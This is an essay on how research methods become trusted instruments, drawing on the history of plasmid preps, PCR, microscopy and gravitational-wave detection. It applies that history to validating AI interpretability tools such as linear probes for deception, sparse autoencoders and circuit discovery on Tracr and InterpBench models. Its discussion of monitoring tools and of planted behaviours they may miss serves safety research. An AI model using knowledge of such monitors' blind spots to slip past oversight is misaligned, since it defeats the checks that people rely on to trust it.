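# How research methods become trusted instruments, and which AI interpretability tools have done so

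## Calibration, standardization and black-boxing: how a technique becomes an instrument

Many laboratory techniques begin as research problems and end as routine equipment. Biologists now routinely copy DNA in a benchtop machine, a technique whose reliability was disputed in journals and courtrooms thirty or forty years ago. Three processes recur in accounts of such changes by historians, philosophers and sociologists of science. Calibration means checking or adjusting a method's output against cases with known answers. Standardization means fixing the materials, settings and procedure so that different users do the same thing. Black-boxing is the stage at which users attend only to a method's inputs and outputs, and no longer to its workings.

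Calibration, standardization and black-boxing need not happen in that order. A method can spread as a convenient kit before anyone has measured how often it gives the wrong answer. That possibility matters for AI interpretability tools, a young family of methods that examine what happens inside a neural network to explain, detect or predict its behaviour. AI developers have begun to offer results from these tools as evidence about whether a model is safe, so it helps to know what earlier techniques went through before people relied on them.

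### An everyday example: the plasmid prep

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their main chromosome. Biologists splice a gene into a plasmid, put the plasmid into bacteria and let the bacteria multiply. They then separate the plasmid from the rest of the cell, a procedure called a plasmid prep. In the common version, the biologist bursts the cells with an alkaline detergent solution, neutralizes the mixture so that the proteins and the chromosome clump together, spins the clumps out in a centrifuge and recovers the plasmid from the remaining liquid.

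The result is a clear drop that looks much the same whether the prep worked or failed, so the biologist checks it. She cuts a sample with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cleaves DNA at particular sequences, and uses an electric field to pull the pieces through a slab of gel, where short pieces travel faster than long ones. In the next lane she runs a "ladder", a mixture of fragments whose lengths the supplier has established. If her fragments line up with the lengths that the plasmid's map predicts, she accepts the prep. A careful biologist also runs a plasmid from an earlier, successful prep. This is a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present, so a working method must find it. If the control lane is blank, the procedure has failed and she can't conclude anything about the new sample.

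One might worry that this is circular, since someone had to measure the ladder too. Nora Mills Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), argues that calibration need not be. A useful calibration employs a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for, and it relies on procedures that people worked out beforehand. Those procedures rest on others in turn. In practice the chain stops at tentative assumptions, which later results can contradict and which scientists then refine. (The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that scientists can always get out this way, for reasons he named the experimenters' regress: a good detector is one that gives the right result, and only a good detector can reveal the right result.)

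Gene cloning became standardized largely through a book. Angela Creager's *Recipes for recombining DNA* (2020) describes how even insiders struggled to keep up in the 1970s. One of the scientists who cloned the first mouse gene told her that everyone kept folders and notebook scraps of techniques that had arrived by letter, by telephone or from meeting talks. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's 1980 summer course on cloning the genes of higher organisms drew 172 applicants for sixteen places. Tom Maniatis, Ed Fritsch and Joe Sambrook turned the course protocols into *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual* (1982), which molecular biologists called the bible and which sold over 200,000 copies across its editions. With the manual, an outsider to the field could clone a gene without knowing someone who knew how.

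Companies then sold the procedure as a kit, with reagents and instructions in one box. For *Give Us a Protocol and We Will Rise a Lab* (2014), the sociologist Stefano Crabu spent twelve weeks watching a team at a cancer institute in northern Italy that purified its plasmids with such a kit. Some of the laboratory's kits cost up to 10,000 euros, and a technician explained that authors have to name the kit whenever they publish. The team departed from the kit's instructions, even though a kit should lead different users to do the same thing. The instructions included a double spin in the centrifuge, but the team's centrifuge did not seem to suit the kit, so the team used a technique with sterile gauze instead. A junior researcher copied the local version onto the official protocol by hand. He added that people with enough experience could do it their own way.

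The sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch examined the "ritual and rationality" in how the prep is performed in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique* (1992). In their view, written instructions alone do not produce agreement among scientists. In *Instructed actions in, of and as molecular biology* (1995), Lynch and Jordan attribute that agreement to the work of fitting methods to local circumstances.

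Jordan and Lynch then turned to the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeated cycles of heating and cooling. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so thirty cycles can yield about a billion from one. A National Science Foundation grant that began in July 1992 funded them to follow PCR while companies were packaging it as an easy-to-use "black box" for hospitals, forensic laboratories and research groups. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (1998), they interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic case workers. They found that PCR was a stable product with standard uses in many settings, but also a highly flexible and often troublesome procedure. Lawyers scrutinized it in detail at the O. J. Simpson trial.

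Lynch (2002) observes in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology* that both biologists and sociologists assume protocols do not describe exactly what people do. This difference begins to matter in court, where defence attorneys have built cross-examinations of forensic technicians on it. Administrators, however, treat the paperwork as a stand-in for the practice.

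Standards bodies have had to decide how strictly to specify a procedure that was still changing. When the standards body ASTM (1997) issued guidance on PCR, its subcommittee deliberately wrote principles and criteria instead of a standard procedure, because it reasoned that a list of requirements "would probably soon become outdated".

Fieldwork of this kind shows that practice varies under the same label. Finding out how much the variation changes the results requires an experiment in which several laboratories process the same sample and compare what they get.

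### Hacking on why microscopists believe what they see

All of this assumes that the method shows something real, and for the microscope that was in serious doubt. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of living tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He complained that when people observe in obscurity, each sees in his own way. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules, which were in fact produced by the instrument, belonged to living matter. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking writes that Bichat's ban was perfectly sensible at the time, and asks what changed.

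Part of his answer is that microscopists manipulate what they look at. A biologist can push a fine glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw on a hand-sized plunger, and watch fluid ooze from the needle's tip. If the needle appears where she put it and the cell responds as a punctured cell should, she has reason to believe the rest of the picture.

Agreement between unrelated devices supplies another part. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots that biologists call dense bodies. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that the electron beam produced them. He put platelet slices on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then prepared the slices with striking patterns of dots for a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the specimen re-emits. The letters ensured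 that both pictures showed the same piece of the same cell. The dots were in the same places in both, and Skaer knew within five minutes of examining the finished pictures that he had been wrong. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically, and Hacking holds that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for both to produce the same false pattern time and again.

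The way the grid is made gives a further reason to trust the image. Manufacturers draw the grid large in pen and ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the original letters on the speck of metal. Viewers know the image is right because people made the grid with those letters, so the grid can be used to calibrate the microscope.

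Trust in an instrument depends less on theory than one might expect. Hacking says that one needs theory to make a microscope but not to use one. In 1873 Ernst Abbe showed that a microscope forms its image by diffraction, the bending of light as it passes fine structures. This overturned what people had believed about how the instrument worked, but they went on trusting the images. Scientists also kept trusting the field emission microscope's pictures of ring-shaped molecules, which they first took for shadows and later reinterpreted as diffraction patterns.

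He considers agreement between instruments an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief, one that works alongside biochemistry and an understanding of what the structures do. Even a clear image does not settle what it shows. He recalls a 1947 cover of *Life* magazine that announced "the first photograph of the gene". The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that the title made no sense, given what anyone then understood a gene to be.

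The grid is also a limited test because metal survives handling that can damage cells. Living cells are mostly transparent, and most of the dyes that make them visible are poisons, so the viewer often sees a dead and possibly damaged cell. A microscope could reproduce every letter on the grid and still show, in the next specimen, a structure that the dye had created.

### Franklin's strategies for trusting a result

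Often only one kind of instrument can do the job, or nobody can reach the object to interfere with it. No one injects fluid into a distant galaxy. Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of experiment, accepts Hacking's answer as correct but incomplete, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) he adds seven further strategies:

1. Experimenters check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena. A new spectrometer should find the Balmer series, the familiar set of spectral lines of hydrogen.
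2. They look for artifacts that they know must be present. Chemists who had to dissolve a substance before taking its infrared spectrum expected to see the solvent's spectrum on top, and seeing it gave them confidence in the rest.
3. They eliminate plausible errors and rival explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings first ruled out faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and interactions with the planet's surroundings.
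4. They argue from the pattern in the results. Galileo's primitive telescope might have produced spurious specks of light, but hardly specks that eclipsed one another and obeyed Kepler's third law of planetary motion.
5. They compare the results with an independently supported theory of the phenomenon. Two experiments put the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, at about 81 and 80 GeV/c², where theory predicted 82.
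6. They use an apparatus that rests on a well-supported theory, as the electron microscope and the radio telescope do.
7. They use statistics. In the 1960s particle physicists accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it stood three standard deviations above the background, which had a 0.27% chance of happening in any single bin. Then someone pointed out how many graphs the field was plotting each year. Bumps of that size were bound to turn up by luck, and physicists raised the bar to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%.

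Franklin does not claim that any of these, alone or together, guarantees a correct result. Physicists use as many as they conveniently can, and some results that pass still turn out to be wrong. Boyd gives the example of the OPERA experiment, whose physicists reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, then revised their interpretation after finding a disconnected cable. Agreement with theory can also mislead. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas, measuring a magnetic property of the electron, stopped looking for systematic errors once they obtained the value their model of orbiting electrons predicted. Because the measurement was important, others repeated it many times, and the value physicists finally accepted contradicted the model.

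Franklin's list also has no weights. It gives good reasons for belief but no rule for how many are enough, and competent people differ. The historian Peter Galison found that members of one collaboration, the Gargamelle neutrino experiment, were convinced by different evidence. Several relied on one striking photograph of a neutrino hitting an electron, and others on a statistical difference between the candidate events and the background. Franklin's strategies are also meant for experimenters defending their own results. Someone who buys a kit uses few of them and relies on others having done so.

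### What happens when users stop asking

Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of molecular biology, introduced terms for this shift in *Toward a History of Epistemic Things* (1997). An "epistemic thing" is what researchers are trying to find out about and cannot yet fully define. "Technical objects" are the stable materials and instruments they use to investigate it. The difference lies in the role, so the same item can move from one category to the other, as plasmids did. Around 1950, plasmids were part of the puzzle of how bacteria exchange genes. By the 1960s, as Creager recounts, researchers were using these natural carriers of genes to map bacterial genes, and by the late 1970s a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco had designed the plasmid most widely used for cloning. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow told a similar story about PCR at Cetus, the company where it originated.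 In a passage quoted in *Social construction of technical knowledge* (2015), he describes the concept becoming an experimental system, the system becoming a technique, and techniques becoming concepts again.

Rheinberger's distinction explains why research needs both epistemic things and technical objects, because nobody can investigate something unknown with equipment that is equally unknown. It doesn't provide a test of whether a technical object deserves its role, since an object can fill that role without being accurate.

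The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour described the end state of this process in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), where he defined black-boxing as the way scientific and technical work becomes "invisible by its own success". When a machine runs well or people regard a fact as settled, they look only at inputs and outputs, so the most successful methods become the most opaque.

Much of science depends on researchers being able to use methods without fully understanding them. Hacking remarks that hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, yet they see perfectly well with their microscopes. A neuroscientist who had to re-derive gene cloning before using it would have little time left to study the brain. When users can take a method for granted, they can put their effort into what it lets them study, and others can build further methods on it.

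Crabu's laboratory also shows what standardized kits can hide. A senior biologist there complained that now that kits had standardized everything, people were losing skills they used to learn by working beside someone experienced. The manufacturer prints "PROB" on the kit to indicate that results are probabilistic and have a margin of error, and the biologist reminded younger staff that they had to know about such margins to use a kit properly. The technician worried that a supplier might replace a reagent and that workers who knew the protocol by heart would not notice unless someone had written the change in the logbook. She said the laboratory had already been through situations like that.

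Latour's account explains why nobody in that laboratory would think to look, but it doesn't address whether the method deserved to become a black box. Users may ignore how a method works because people have tested it thoroughly, or because everyone around them ignores it too, and the two cases look alike from the outside. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that studies in this tradition were formulaic and narrow. Telling whether a method deserves its users' trust takes the sort of evidence that Hacking and Franklin describe.

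### Interpretability tools and five questions to put to them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Anyone with access to the network can read them, but no programmer chose what they mean, so researchers need methods to interpret them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active "features", which people can try to label. Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Activation-to-text tools use a language model to describe what another model's activations represent.

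These tools have one advantage over the microscope, because researchers can overwrite any activation exactly and see how the output changes, without the side effects of putting a needle into a cell. But it is harder to get independent agreement between them. A probe and a sparse autoencoder usually read the same activations from the same model and share any resulting blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. Researchers also mostly can't use Franklin's appeal to a well-supported theory of the apparatus, because no settled theory describes how trained networks represent what they have learned. Trust in these tools therefore depends more on calibration and on five questions that apply to any technique becoming an instrument.

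1. What known cases did people check the method on? The ladder in the gel, the lettered grid and the hydrogen spectrum all had answers that someone had established by other means. A feature label that merely sounds right has had no such check.

2. Do those cases resemble the unknown ones? A metal grid tests whether a microscope resolves small shapes and leaves open what a dye does to a cell. A network that researchers built or trained to contain a known answer may likewise be an easier subject than one that nobody prepared.

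3. Do independent users agree? This was Bichat's complaint in 1800. The Italian laboratory is a reminder that two groups can name the same kit in their papers and follow different steps.

4. Has anyone measured the error rates and the conditions under which the method fails? "PROB" on a box warns that errors occur, which is a long way from knowing how often, or with which samples. The particle physicists had a number, and even so had to revise their standard when they counted how many times they were looking.

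5. Have its developers defined the use? PCR went to research laboratories, hospitals and crime laboratories with the same chemistry in each. A false result costs a researcher perhaps an afternoon. In a criminal case it can help to convict someone, and a method that is good enough for the bench may need a much lower error rate, and much better records, before a court should hear it.

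## Gravitational-wave detectors and tests with artificial signals

A biologist who doubts her plasmid prep can run a plasmid from an earlier prep beside it for comparison. Physicists who began looking for gravitational waves in the 1960s had no such reference. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that accelerating masses give off waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through, but nobody had detected such a wave or could make one strong enough to detect. Physicists therefore tested their detectors with artificial signals, and they disagreed about what those tests proved.

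### Weber's metal bars

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung aluminium bars weighing about a ton and a half from wires in vacuum chambers. A passing gravitational wave should set a bar ringing at its natural frequency, about 1,660 vibrations per second. Crystals that produce a voltage under pressure turned the ringing into an electrical signal.

Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so a jump in a single bar means little. Weber compared two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne, near Chicago, and counted the moments when both jumped together. To learn how often this happened by chance, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. A gravitational wave would cross between the two sites in a fraction of a second, so coincidences between records shifted by half a minute had to be accidental. The shifted records gave him a null, the result a method gives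 when there is nothing to find. The unshifted records showed more coincidences than the null, and in 1969 Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, at a rate of about seven events a day.

That rate was about 1,000 times what physicists calculated from general relativity, as Allan Franklin recounts in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017). Levine and Garwin (1975) explained in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* that if the sources lay in our galaxy, each event would have turned a large fraction of the sun's mass into radiation. At a few events a day, much of the galaxy would have disappeared within 100 million years, but other evidence put its age at around ten billion years.

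Other physicists took the claim seriously anyway. According to Franklin and Collins (2016), James Levine later said that he and others decided to attempt replications mainly because Weber's events seemed to follow sidereal time, which is measured by the stars rather than the sun. Six groups built their own detectors, and none found the waves.

### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972 to learn how they decided whose experiment to believe. He concluded that the six failures could not settle the question by themselves.

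1. The correct result of the experiment depends on whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth.
2. To find that out, physicists must build a good detector and look.
3. To know whether a detector is good, they must see whether it gives the correct result.
4. They do not know the correct result until they have done step 2.

Physicists can usually escape this circle because they know what a successful experiment should produce. Collins had also followed a scientist who struggled to build a copy of a new kind of laser. A working one could vaporize concrete, so nobody argued about whether it worked. The early gravitational-wave detectors had no comparable test. Written instructions also convey only part of the skill of experimenting, so a group that found nothing might have built a poor detector or shown that there was nothing to find.

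The bars, electronics and statistics differed from laboratory to laboratory, and any of these differences could explain why one group saw something and another did not. If physicists had trusted everyone's detectors, they could have concluded that the waves existed only in the frequency band to which Weber's bars responded. Weber found fault with all six replications, and his critics found fault with five of them. When Collins asked scientists why they believed one group over another, they mentioned the experimenter's honesty and reputation, the size of his laboratory or university, whether he worked in industry, and his nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish the validity of a finding in this field.

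Collins's inference needs the further premise that scientists would have relied only on scientific criteria if they had had them. As Feiten points out in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

### The electrostatic pulse

An artificial signal seems to offer a way out of the circle. If the detector registers a known kick to the bar, physicists learn that it works without having to know whether gravitational waves exist. Levine and Richard Garwin, who worked at IBM, tested their own detector this way. They placed a metal plate, about ten centimetres across, less than two millimetres from the end of the bar and applied a short burst of voltage, timed to the bar's own vibration. The electric attraction pulled on the bar and set it vibrating. They could calculate the energy of the kick from the plate's size, its distance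 from the bar, the voltage and the bar's mass.

Levine and Garwin then introduced 100 of these pulses at random times, each with three times the bar's average thermal energy, and ran their normal analysis without marking which events were artificial. The program found 98. In 27 days of data from December 1973, only one of about 41 million values stood substantially above the noise. Because of the pulse test, a critic could not simply blame this result on their lack of skill, but had to explain how the detector missed gravitational waves when it caught nearly every pulse of that size.

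Weber's way of analysing the data did much worse on such pulses, for a reason that takes a little arithmetic. A bar is already vibrating when a pulse arrives. Call the size of that vibration *a*, and the size of the vibration that the pulse would produce in a bar at rest *p*. The energy of a vibration is proportional to its size squared. When the two combine, the new energy is proportional to

*a*² + *p*² + 2*ap* cos *θ*,

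where *θ* is the angle by which the two vibrations are out of step. If *a* and *p* are equal, the pulse can quadruple the bar's energy or bring the bar to a dead stop, depending only on when it arrives. Weber's preferred "nonlinear" algorithm looked for changes in energy that crossed a threshold, so a pulse that arrived at the wrong moment could leave little trace. The "linear" algorithm that his critics used kept track of the timing of the vibration as well as its size. It predicted how the bar would have gone on vibrating undisturbed and subtracted that from what the bar did. What remained was *p*, plus noise, whatever the bar had been doing beforehand.

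Franklin states that neither Weber nor his critics could detect the calibration pulses with Weber's procedure. That may be slightly too strong, since a 1976 paper by Weber and colleagues shows his algorithm responding to one. But Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses.

In Weber's own data, the nonlinear algorithm sometimes gave an excess of coincidences above four standard deviations over long periods in which the linear one gave essentially nothing. He reasoned that if the linear algorithm was better at short pulses, gravitational waves could not be short pulses, and he proposed that they lasted longer than his critics expected. This argument assumes that he was detecting waves at all, which was the point in dispute.

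Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the metal, which would make a bar more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this with artificial signals too. They injected pulses that would be detectable only if stored energy amplified them, and in two months they detected none. They then injected five equal pulses in a row. If the metal held stored energy, the first pulse should have used some of it and left less to amplify the last, but all five came out at the same height.

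Another researcher questioned electrostatic calibration because an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. He tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar, whose gravity would pull on the large one at regular intervals. Collins observes that Weber could have rejected such tests as well, because they produce the ordinary gravitational pull of a nearby moving mass and not a wave. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept electrostatic calibration.

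The objection about one end of the bar is only partly valid. Once the bar is ringing at its natural frequency, the crystals and everything after them receive the same kind of motion, whatever started it. The pulse is therefore a good test of the crystals and the amplifier, and of the software for signals of about the same duration. It cannot test the calculation of how hard a real wave would shake the bar.

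### Franklin's other reasons for rejecting Weber's claim

Franklin concedes that the case is unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that in most experiments the surrogate signal is clearly adequate, and that when its adequacy is unclear, physicists put considerable effort into establishing it. He argues, though, that calibration was one of several reasons to reject Weber's claim.

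The critics had swapped data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They had also run Weber's nonlinear algorithm on their own data and searched for longer pulses, in case he was right about the shape of the waves, but still found nothing. The physicists Kafka and Schnupp, who had made their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible, reported that neither type of algorithm gave "the slightest hint" of something affecting both detectors at once.

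Weber's analysis also contained mistakes, which Garwin listed in a 1974 letter published with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. The physicist David Douglass had found a programming error in the Maryland group's software, which handled data in blocks of 1,000 time slots. When a jump in one bar fell in the first or last slot of a block, the program wrongly matched it with the next jump in the other bar. This error alone had created nearly all the "real" coincidences in a four-day tape that Douglass checked.

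Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences, at 2.6 standard deviations, between his detector in Maryland and one that Douglass ran at the University of Rochester. His group had assumed that the two clocks kept the same time, but one was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other on Greenwich Mean Time. The coincidences were therefore between events more than four hours apart, whereas a gravitational wave would reach both detectors within a fraction of a second of each other.

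Garwin's letter also cited a simulation by Levine, which indicated that Weber's electronic filter should have spread any genuine signal across several time slots, yet Weber's coincidences fell into one. The letter reported that Levine had shown how easily the choice of threshold could produce a false result. He divided two streams of random numbers into 40 segments and, for each segment, picked whichever of nine combinations of thresholds gave the most coincidences. The random numbers then showed a six-standard-deviation excess of coincidences.

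Weber disputed nearly every criticism. He replied that Garwin had never analysed a Maryland tape, that the first IBM detector had a tenth of the mass of his own smallest operating one, and that two other laboratories had made larger errors than his when they processed the same tape. He said the tape still gave eight events a day after corrections. In 1976 he published results at a range of thresholds and found an excess at all of them. Levine, using random numbers, showed only that selection could produce such an excess, and nobody tried to answer Weber's new analysis in print. Franklin writes that Weber had by then lost all credibility on the subject.

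### What survives of each position

Collins argues that the evidence allowed more than one interpretation until somebody closed off the alternatives. He denies that he ever accused Weber's critics of irrationality or claimed that replication was impossible. According to Collins, Garwin closed off the alternatives by stating flatly that Weber was wrong, although the results were ambivalent. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper, saying they had looked and found nothing, "would have just sunk without trace". Collins thinks calibration helped to end the dispute in a similar way, because once Weber accepted the pulses as a fair stand-in for gravitational waves, he had fewer ways to interpret the results.

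In their joint chapter, Franklin and Collins still disagree about method and about what particular scientists intended, but they no longer see their dispute as one of deep principle. Both accept that social factors play a part in how scientists come to accept results. Franklin had worked largely from published papers, and Collins from interviews conducted while the scientists were still arguing. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) offers another reconciliation, in which social facts can be evidence, so that a group's credibility can be a good reason to trust or distrust its results.

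The clock error is the hardest fact to reconcile with a strong version of the regress. Physicists did not need to know whether gravitational waves exist, or what shape they have, to see that Weber's method had produced an excess where there was nothing to find. The same is true of the programming error. So Franklin is right that physicists had good grounds for rejecting Weber's evidence, and that those grounds did not depend on anyone's nationality or prestige.

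But a faulty analysis does not show that there are no waves. The critics' failure to detect waves is evidence against Weber's claim only if their detectors would have responded to them, and Collins's point holds here. Calibration suggests that they would have, but only on the assumption that the pulse and the wave have nearly the same effect, which calibration cannot check. Scientists have to support the assumption some other way, sometimes with facts that everyone involved already accepts. *Calibrating Chromatography* (2022) gives an example from the early twentieth century, when chemists were arguing over Mikhail Tswett's new method for studying plant pigments. Tswett had neither a theory of the method nor a standard calibration experiment, but he could show that it was reliable for chlorophyll by appealing to material facts that chemists already agreed on.

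### LIGO's calibration laser and the fake signal of 2010

Physicists first detected a gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, using the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). Each of its two detectors has two perpendicular arms four kilometres long. A passing wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, and laser light bouncing between mirrors in the arms reveals the difference. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) gives the changes in length as 1/10,000 of a proton's diameter.

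LIGO's operators still calibrate with a surrogate signal. They shine a second laser on a mirror at the end of an arm and vary the laser's power. The pressure of the light moves the mirror slightly, by an amount they can calculate from the laser's power and the mirror's mass. They then compare that amount with what the detector records. When the LIGO and Virgo collaborations announced the detection in 2016, they reported a calibration uncertainty of less than 10% in amplitude and 10 degrees in phase. The calibration shows how the detector responds to a given change in arm length, but the link from a wave to that change has to come from general relativity. A critic could therefore raise the old objection that pushing one mirror is not equivalent to a passing wave.

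LIGO used blind injections to test the people who search its data. In September 2010 a few authorized people secretly moved the mirrors in the pattern that two merging stars would produce. Their colleagues knew that someone might insert a fake signal but not when, and they analysed the event as a possible discovery. They had drafted a paper by the time the project's leaders revealed in March 2011 that the signal was fake. The physicists called the event "Big Dog", after the constellation Canis Major, from which it seemed to come.

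Such a test covers every step from the movement of the mirrors to the draft paper. It can show whether a team would recognize a signal of a certain strength and shape, and whether the team's estimates of its source are right. But one success gives little information about how often the team would miss such a signal. The test does not measure how often the team would mistake noise for a signal, which they have to estimate by shifting the records in time, as Weber did. It also cannot show what they would do with a wave of unexpected shape, because the people who design the fake signal rely on the same theory as the people who look for it.

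Collins followed the analysis of Big Dog and of an earlier blind injection, the "Equinox Event", and found that even in these cases the data did not settle matters. The analysis rested on assumptions and customary procedures that the physicists could not prove by calculation, so they had to agree on what the data meant. After the 2015 detection, he writes, physicists will be able to judge an experiment's competence by its outcome. A laser builder can similarly test a laser by firing it at a block of concrete.

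### Calibrating for a particle nobody has seen

Some experimenters can test an instrument on a known phenomenon similar to the one they are looking for. Giacomo Morpurgo was searching for particles with one third or two thirds of the electron's charge. His apparatus at first measured a continuous spread of charges, which contradicted decades of measurements showing that charge comes in whole units. He moved its metal plates further apart and then measured whole units. Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that no one could trust the apparatus to look for fractional charges until it had produced this result.

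Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together near Geneva, do this on a much larger scale. Before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they had no sample of it to test their detectors on. They first calibrated the parts of each detector separately and checked them against one another, then used familiar particles made in the collisions. A top quark, for example, quickly decays and often leaves a W boson that breaks up into two sprays of particles, called jets. Other experiments have measured the W boson's mass, so the mass calculated from the two jets should match it. If it doesn't, the physicists correct their jet energy scale, then use it both to measure the top quark and to look for new particles.

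This fits Franklin's picture, in which calibration is independent of the result, less neatly, because the same collisions can serve for both calibration and measurement. It is like checking a mercury thermometer against other mercury thermometers made of different glass, whereas the earlier tests of the separate parts were more like checking it against a gas thermometer. The procedure still avoids the regress, because the mass of the W boson comes from other experiments and the earlier tests did not depend on the top quark. Physicists also detect a Higgs boson only through the ordinary particles it decays into, and they can calibrate on those.

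### When an artificial signal is informative

An artificial signal is informative only to the extent that it resembles the real one in the ways that affect the instrument's response. An electric tug on the end of a bar is very different from a wave from a distant star, but both leave the bar ringing at the same frequency, and the crystals respond to the ringing. The two algorithms also responded to a signal's duration, so a test with short pulses left open how well each would do on long ones. The critics closed that gap only when they also searched for long pulses.

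An instrument can also pass every test on one kind of signal and fail to detect another. In the search for weak neutral currents, a then-unobserved interaction in which no charge passes between particles, physicists originally designed one detector to record a collision only if it produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Neutral currents do not produce muons, so the detector could have recorded muon-producing collisions perfectly for years without detecting a neutral current. The physicists changed the design only after others convinced them that the search was important. Similarly, an interpretability tool that finds a behaviour researchers have deliberately planted in a language model may miss other kinds of behaviour.

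## Interpretability tools tested on compiled programs and planted behaviours

Like the physicists with their electrostatic pulses, people who test interpretability tools have to rely on artificial cases. They can write a mechanism into a neural network, or train a behaviour into one, and then check whether a tool finds it. They want to know whether the tool would also work on a model whose behaviours arose from ordinary training.

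### Tracr: from a written program to weights

Language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) compute on each token's list separately. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each component does. Usually nobody knows what method the trained network uses to perform its task, so there is nothing to check an interpretability tool's description of that method against.

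Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, started from the mechanism instead. They wrote a compiler that takes a short program and generates the weights of a transformer that carries it out. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It traces the program and draws a graph with one node for each operation.
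2. It works out which values each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are.
3. It translates each operation into a component. Operations on single tokens become MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads.
4. It assigns the components to layers, so that nothing runs before the results it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
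6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished network for the "x" program keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is an "x", and one holds the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP detects each "x", and a single attention head then computes the fraction by averaging. The network's other two layers do nothing.

Anyone can run an interpretability tool on a compiled transformer and check the result against the program it was compiled from. Lindner and colleagues compare earlier interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever testing it on a familiar shape. Their compiled transformers serve the same purpose as the metal grid whose letters a microscopist already knows.

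Compiled transformers are much cleaner than trained networks, though. Because every variable has its own dimensions, most of the weights and activations are zero, which makes it easy for a method to separate the components that matter from the rest. Ordinary training, which adjusts weights little by little to reduce errors, doesn't produce networks like that. Many researchers also think that trained networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Compiled transformers have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that nobody can tune a circuit-finding method on networks so unlike the ones it is meant for.

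Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network needed only six of its 14 dimensions and lost no accuracy. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs, apparently because it had switched to a different way of encoding each number's destination. The compressed network was more like a trained one, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked. They recommended treating tests on compiled transformers as a "minimum bar" and not as a full validation.

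### InterpBench: realistic weights with a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted both realistic weights and a known circuit. They used activation patching, which means running a network on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from another input, and seeing how the output changes. The training goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a compiled transformer as the reference, and pair each of its working components with a component of a new, untrained network that has some to spare.
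2. Patch a component of the reference, and patch its partner in the new network in the same way.
3. Adjust the new network's weights so that the two outputs agree.
4. Patch a component of the new network that has no partner, and penalize the network if its output changes.
5. Penalize wrong answers when nothing is patched.

Gupta and colleagues added step 4 to an older method. To see why it matters, suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and only one of the new network's three components has a partner. That component could compute 3*x* + 2 while another adds *x* and the last subtracts it. The network would always give the right answer, and patching the partnered component would always have the right effect, even though the two components supposedly outside the circuit were influencing the output. When the researchers trained networks without step 4, components outside the circuit affected the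 output, but with step 4 they had very little effect.

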